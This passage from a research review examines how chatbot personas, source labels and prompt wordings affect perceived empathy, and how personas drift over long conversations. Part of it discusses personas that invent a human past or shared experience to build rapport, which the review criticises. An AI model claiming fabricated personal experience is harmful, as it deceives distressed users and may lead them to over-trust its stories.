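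All the human replies came from strangers, who had no more history with the participant than the chatbot did. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron says he might accept a less empathetic reply if it came from someone he knew very well. Joshua Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. The paradox suggests that people may choose humans because they want to hear from a human. If so, a chatbot persona with an invented human past imitates what they want without supplying it.

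### Why the label experiments disagree

Some experiments found no effect of the label. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people a potential partner's dating profile with ten personal answers. A language model had written all the answers, but some participants believed the partner was human and others believed it was an AI. The label made no significant difference to their romantic interest or closeness, but how good and how humanlike the answers seemed did matter. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, had 279 people vent to what they thought was an AI or a human-assisted service. Both gave AI-generated replies, and stress and loneliness fell by comparable amounts.

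These results don't clearly contradict the others, because the label effects elsewhere are small. If the true effect is a *d* of 0.27, as in the medical advice study, an experiment with about 150 people per group, roughly the size of these two, would miss it about a third of the time. Finding no significant difference in either study is therefore compatible with a modest penalty, though not with a large one.

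Another apparent disagreement arises because some experiments compare replies that differ in wording as well as in label. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers considered an AI's replies more compassionate than people's even when they knew who had written them. The AI label may still have lowered ratings. In the doctor experiment, the label lowered them by about 0.3 points, but the AI's wording raised them by about 1.0, so the AI was still rated higher. With the same label effect, better human writers could be rated above the AI.

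The two experiments by Festor and colleagues suggest that how noticeable the label is also matters. Whose feelings are at stake probably matters too. Wenger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which the same kind of reply seemed less empathic when it was labeled as AI, and in at least one of them the readers had written about their own troubles. Someone who is upset may care more about whether anybody is really listening than someone rating advice to a stranger does. But Hu's participants were also talking about themselves, so this can't be the whole explanation.

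Readers may use different standards for the two labels. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that people expect AI to have little capacity for emotion, and that after minor upsets these low expectations can make its support seem more effective. Readers might likewise be impressed by a chatbot's dating profile that they would find unremarkable from a person. If so, they could give equal ratings under both labels without seeing the two partners as equals.

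None of these experiments varies both the source label and whether the reply claims shared experience, as a test of personas would need to do. Researchers could give people in distress the same reply with and without "I went through this too", and tell them that it came from a person, an AI, or an AI playing a fictional character. If the claim helped only under the human label, its effect would depend on people believing it. If it helped under all three labels, the benefit would come from the specific and relevant story.

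### The argument over invented experience

Invented experience is false, and it can also mislead users about what is likely to happen to them. In the system by Oh and colleagues, the prompt requires each character to have overcome the problem, so every user who wants to leave a stable job will meet a character who had a similar worry and overcame it. That story is no better evidence than a model's invented caregiving memories, because the system would have produced a happy ending for any plan.

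Telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't fully solve this. They would know that the chatbot never had a manager, but not whether the story about the promotion happened to anyone. They might reasonably guess that a model trained on so much human writing was repeating a real case.

Oh and colleagues warn that in areas like trauma or medical advice, a persona that pretends to share a user's experience could lead people to trust it too much and discourage them from seeking professional help. They expected much less immediate risk from conversations about career worries. Kleinert and colleagues want safeguards against the use of AI to create deceptive social connections. Their results give some reason for concern, because the invented students worked best when participants wrongly believed they were real.

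Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, set out a view focused on the recipient, in which asking whether empathy is real may miss the point if a reply makes someone feel cared for, especially as a chatbot doesn't tire and is available at any hour. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on how the recipient sees its source, because a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. But the parent in this example does care, so the example shows that real care can be valuable even when the recipient doesn't recognise it, not that the appearance of care is equally valuable.

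The recipient's view better supports using a fictional peer that the user knows is fictional. People get comfort and ideas from novels without believing that the characters exist, and a character who shares the user's worry could work similarly. The profile page in Oh and colleagues' system could state that an AI wrote the five characters from the user's answers and that none of their stories happened. Users could still pick the character whose perspective seemed most helpful.

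One notice at the start probably wouldn't be enough. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, nearly a third of participants couldn't correctly recall instructions they had seen minutes earlier, even though the researchers had reminded them of the author three times. Instead, each of a character's replies could carry a visible label, and the model could drop the character whenever the user asked whether something had really happened or was about to act on it.

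Telling users that the stories are fiction might make the character less effective, and Oh and colleagues could test this by adding a group that was told. If rapport stayed high, developers would have no good reason to hide that the stories are made up. If it collapsed, the original benefit must have depended on a false belief, which is a poor basis for supporting someone in trouble. A chatbot can still offer the useful part of the story as advice.

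## Tests across prompt wordings, models and long conversations

If replies written under "You are a woman" score 0.2 points higher for empathy than replies under "You are a helpful assistant", the word "woman" could be the cause, but so could the small change in wording or a quirk of the one model tested. A robust persona effect would be larger than the effect of rewording a neutral prompt, go in the same direction in different models, and last through a conversation. Most experiments with users can't test any of this because they use one wording per persona, one model and a chat of a few minutes. The large tests that can check it have mostly measured something other than empathy.

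### 162 personas and 30 helpful assistants

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas by adding "You are a..." to each prompt. The personas included "woman", "nurse", "person with cancer" and Fidel Castro. To control for wording, they used "helpful assistant" and 29 GPT-4 paraphrases of it, such as "supportive aide". They also ran every model with no persona. The models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, are now old.

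The five sets of questions covered common misconceptions, exam subjects, social stereotypes, attitudes, and how offensive or racist certain tweets were. On all five, answers varied more across the 162 personas than across the 30 assistants, whose scores mostly stayed close to those of the model with no persona. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misconceptions differed by 38.6 percentage points between the best persona ("asexual person") and the worst ("person with fascism ideology"). GPT-4 was much steadier, with 4.6 points between its best and worst personas when scores are averaged over the three tests with right answers.

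The gap between the best and worst scores slightly exaggerates how much the personas vary, because 162 personas have more chances than 30 assistant prompts to produce an extreme score. Even if both sets were normally distributed with equal spread, the gap would be about 30% wider for the personas. Comparing variances avoids this problem. The assistant prompts were also a demanding control, since "dependable underling" and "serviceable secretary" change the role as well as the wording.

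One attitude questionnaire was about empathy. The models rated their agreement with its statements from 1 to 5, and Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged the answers over 30 rewordings of the instructions. In all seven models, the scores varied more across personas than across the assistants, which were synonyms for "helpful assistant". The variation across personas was statistically significant in six models, though barely in Mixtral (*p* = 0.049). The variation across the assistants was significant in three, including GPT-4, so changing the synonym sometimes changed a model's self-rated empathy.

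Averaged across the models, the fascist persona had the lowest empathy score, at 2.72, followed by the nationalist at 3.29. Luz de Araujo and Roth report consistent differences between gender personas for traditionalism and strictness about language, but none for empathy. The clearest difference in self-rated empathy therefore comes from an identity people associate with cruelty, which doesn't help a developer choose between a male and a female support chatbot.

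The study's method applies to empathy better than its results do, because none of its tasks had a model comfort anyone. The tasks measured accuracy, beliefs and values, nearly always by having the model pick an option. Free text leaves more room for both a persona and a change of wording to affect the response, so the persona's effect on expressed empathy could be larger or smaller compared with the control.

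### Unpredictable effects on accuracy

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* tested whether giving a model a role, such as lawyer, makes it better at answering questions in fields such as law. It used a different list of 162 roles, 2,410 exam questions and open models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the question's field scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from other fields.

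Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably. But the study's methods for choosing a role in advance did little better than picking at random, and for one model they did worse. The paper concludes that the effects of personas may be largely unpredictable. The gain from choosing roles afterwards could be mostly luck, since a model that switches between two answers has 162 chances to give the right one.

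Luz de Araujo and Roth revisited this question and got a result slightly more favourable to personas. Using no persona still ranked first overall among the 193 settings, but the best expert persona beat it in three of four specialised areas. The psychologist persona, for example, ranked first on psychology questions and 56th overall.

Choosing a "therapist" persona because therapists are empathic may not make a model's replies more empathic, just as choosing a "lawyer" persona may not improve its answers to legal questions. In Ha and colleagues' test, the psychotherapist persona scored slightly lower for emotional reactions than "a person" in all three models.

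### One identity in several formats

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested different wordings of the assistant prompt but not of the personas. However, their list of personas includes some near-synonyms, which show how much a persona's wording can matter. One Gemma model refused to answer 28.7% of the time when given the persona "black person" and 3.0% of the time when given "african american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4's refusal rate was about three times as high for "homosexual person" as for "gay person".

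Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how the wording of a persona prompt affects what models write. They gave models a role in three ways: telling the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asking it to think of such a person, or writing a short interview in which the person states their identity. They combined each of these with three ways of conveying the identity: ordinary words, labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". They wrote each of the nine resulting formats in two phrasings. Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity.

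The interview format and the surnames produced less stereotyped text. Although the prompts were in English, Gemma 3 wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in another language when given the direct format and ordinary words. It wrote all of them in English when given the interview format or a surname.

The two phrasings made much less difference. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that distinguished each group's text from that of white or male personas, then measured how much those counts varied between groups. Switching from ordinary words to surnames reduced this variation by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Switching phrasing changed it by at most 1.0 word, and the change was not significant in any model. Testing a persona prompt by swapping a few words is therefore not enough, because a different format can change the result far more.

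The format mattered less when the models answered opinion surveys. For the best-performing model, the average Wasserstein distance from the answers of real people in each group was 0.14 with direct prompts and 0.12 with interviews, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Replying to someone in distress is more like writing a self-description than choosing a survey option, so format may matter more in empathy studies than in surveys.

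### Consistency from surveys to chat

The same prompt can also produce different behaviour in different models. With the same caregiver persona, Llama produced claims of personal experience and GPT-4o mini generally didn't. The same gender instruction also produced noticeably different characters in three models.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, measured how steadily five open models expressed a persona across surveys, essays, social media posts and chat. The personas specified a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance. For everything except the surveys, GPT-4o judged which traits the text showed. The measure of consistency was entropy, which describes how scattered those judgements are:

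entropy = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *n*

Here *p* is the share of responses showing each trait and *n* is the number of possible traits. If all of a model's responses seem agreeable, the entropy is 0. If nine in ten seem agreeable and one seems antagonistic, it is 0.47, and an even split gives 1.

| Assigned persona | Llama 3.3 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.23 | 0.38 |
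| Personality | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Political stance | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Consistency was higher in surveys, essays and social media posts than in chat. In chat, the models were not significantly more consistent about their assigned traits than about traits nobody had mentioned. The questions were about everyday topics such as music and family, so a conversation about a painful experience might bring out a persona's personality more. Still, a persona that is obvious on a questionnaire may hardly show in chat, where people look for support.

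Reusens and colleagues also looked at which traits appeared, because entropy doesn't show whether a model followed its persona. A model that stayed agreeable when told to be antagonistic would get a perfect score. By default, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious, and keeping them antagonistic was difficult. Ha and colleagues, but with a cynical persona, found it easy to make models colder. These findings are compatible because a persona that shows up in only half of the replies can still lower the average a lot.

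Assigning one trait also changed others. In Qwen 2.5, for example, the sad persona seemed more introverted and less conscientious than the happy one. If a sad persona seemed more empathic, a researcher would have to find out whether its sadness or its introversion was responsible.

### Personas that fade

Adding a second exchange slightly improved consistency in that study, perhaps because the model had more space to express its persona. But personas tend to fade over longer conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself.

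In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, in others. The models gradually slipped out of character in both, but more so when giving ordinary help. Larger models stayed in character better.

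The models went back to writing as they would with no persona rather than becoming erratic, and by the end 41% fewer word patterns distinguished their persona writing from their default writing. If the same happened with a warm persona, its advantage over the default assistant would shrink as the conversation went on. A study that collected one reply per person would then overstate the benefit to someone who talks for an hour.

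Personas also fade in newer models as a conversation goes on. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play students with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the symptoms visible in those messages from 0 to 54. This table shows the average first and last ratings with different kinds of reminder.

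| Reminder to the model | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its persona, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona prompt, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without reminders, nearly three-quarters of the visible symptoms had disappeared after 14 replies. The tailored instructions worked best, but another model wrote them using the same list of symptoms that the raters used, so they may have raised the score more than they improved the portrayal.

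The models may still have been following their persona. The raters saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already explained how they lost their homework has no reason to explain it again. An earlier study by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, supports this explanation. Over nine exchanges of free conversation, ratings of the students with the strongest symptoms fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale. When the other speaker asked set questions about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1.

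Someone describing a painful situation keeps giving a chatbot new occasions to show empathy, just as those questions gave the students new occasions to show ADHD symptoms. A warm persona might therefore last longer in a supportive conversation than these students did. A persona with an invented past could fade sooner, because it can tell the story of its horrible manager only once.

Self-ratings would probably miss any fading. When the same students answered a questionnaire about their own symptoms in free conversation, their answers changed by only about 0.1 points while the visible symptoms declined. Self-ratings can also suggest a persona that the model was never given. In a separate test, models told only "You are a student" rated their own symptoms at 18.2, almost the same as models told to have moderate ADHD (18.0). But raters who read the models' accounts of a school day gave the first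 group 4.4 and the moderate ADHD group 16.6.

The default assistant may also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activations in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems. A study of personas in emotional support therefore needs to measure the default assistant throughout the conversation.

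### How many wordings a comparison needs

An invented example shows why one wording per persona is too few. Suppose that rewording a persona prompt, without changing its meaning, moves the average empathy rating of its replies by a standard deviation of 0.15 points. A researcher tests two personas that have no real difference between them, using one wording each. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of

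√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

A gap of 0.2 points would be unremarkable, and even 0.4 could be due to chance. Collecting ratings on thousands more stories doesn't help, because every story goes through the same two wordings. The researcher would learn very precisely how those two sentences compare, but not how the personas do. With 30 wordings of each persona, the standard error falls to

0.21 / √30 ≈ 0.04

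Roshanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o four personas, each in a single wording, and its average self-rating rose by 0.02 to 0.09 points. If wording mattered as much as in this example, those rises would be far too small to attribute to the personas.

The 0.15 is made up, and there seems to be no published estimate for perceived empathy. It covers only the part of the wording effect that differs between personas. If "Imagine you are a woman" and "Imagine you are a man" both score 0.1 points higher than the versions without "Imagine", the change cancels out when the researcher compares the two personas. Using the same sentence frames for every persona therefore makes the comparison more precise without extra work.

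### A crossed design for empathy

To settle the question for empathy, researchers would need a crossed design, which combines every persona with every wording, model and story to measure how much each one matters. They could compare six versions of a chatbot: the default assistant, "a person", a woman, a man, someone who has been through the same problem, and a plain instruction to be warm. Testing thirty wordings of each version, in several formats, on five models would make 900 combinations.

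No participant could judge all of these. Instead, 1,000 people could each describe a problem of their own and rate one reply from each of the six versions, in random order and without labels. One model would write all six replies to a given person, using wordings picked at random. Several other people could rate the same replies, which would show how much of the variation comes from the rater. Some participants would continue talking with one version for 30 messages and rate it early and late, to test whether any advantage lasts.

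This would be precise enough to be useful. Suppose, again for illustration, that the wordings vary as in the previous example, that the gap between two versions varies from person to person by a standard deviation of 1 point, and that its true size varies between models by 0.1. The standard error of the gap between two versions is then

√(1²/1,000 + 2 × 0.15²/30 + 0.1²/5) ≈ 0.07

The study would have a good chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. The uncertainty in its estimate comes from variation among people, wordings and models. Models contribute the most, so adding a few more would help more than recruiting another thousand participants. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of drift in long coding sessions, includes 23 models, so testing more models is practical.

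No study found so far has used this design for empathy. These come closest:

| Study | Personas | Wordings of each | Models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 3 | Expressed empathy, scored automatically |
| Malik and colleagues | 315, describing the user | 1 | 4 | Emotion recognition and expressed empathy, scored automatically |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | 162 | 1, plus 30 neutral prompts | 7 | Accuracy, attitudes and other judgements |
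| Lutz and colleagues | 15 | 9 formats, 2 phrasings each | 5 | Stereotyping and survey opinions |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | 3 levels of ADHD and a default | 3, or 1 for the default | 5 | ADHD symptoms during a conversation |

The two studies that scored empathy used one wording for each persona and no human raters. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues came closest to a complete test, because they varied the persona, wording and model and followed the conversations over time. They also used language models as raters, but on a sample of 20 texts the scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists. Most of what is missing could be supplied by a similar study that replaced the ADHD symptoms with support for a real problem and had the people with that problem do the rating.

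An average over models could mislead. If a female persona raised perceived empathy by 0.3 points in two models and lowered it by 0.2 in the other three, the average effect would be zero even though the persona had an effect in all five. Most developers use only one or two models, so they would need the results for each model.
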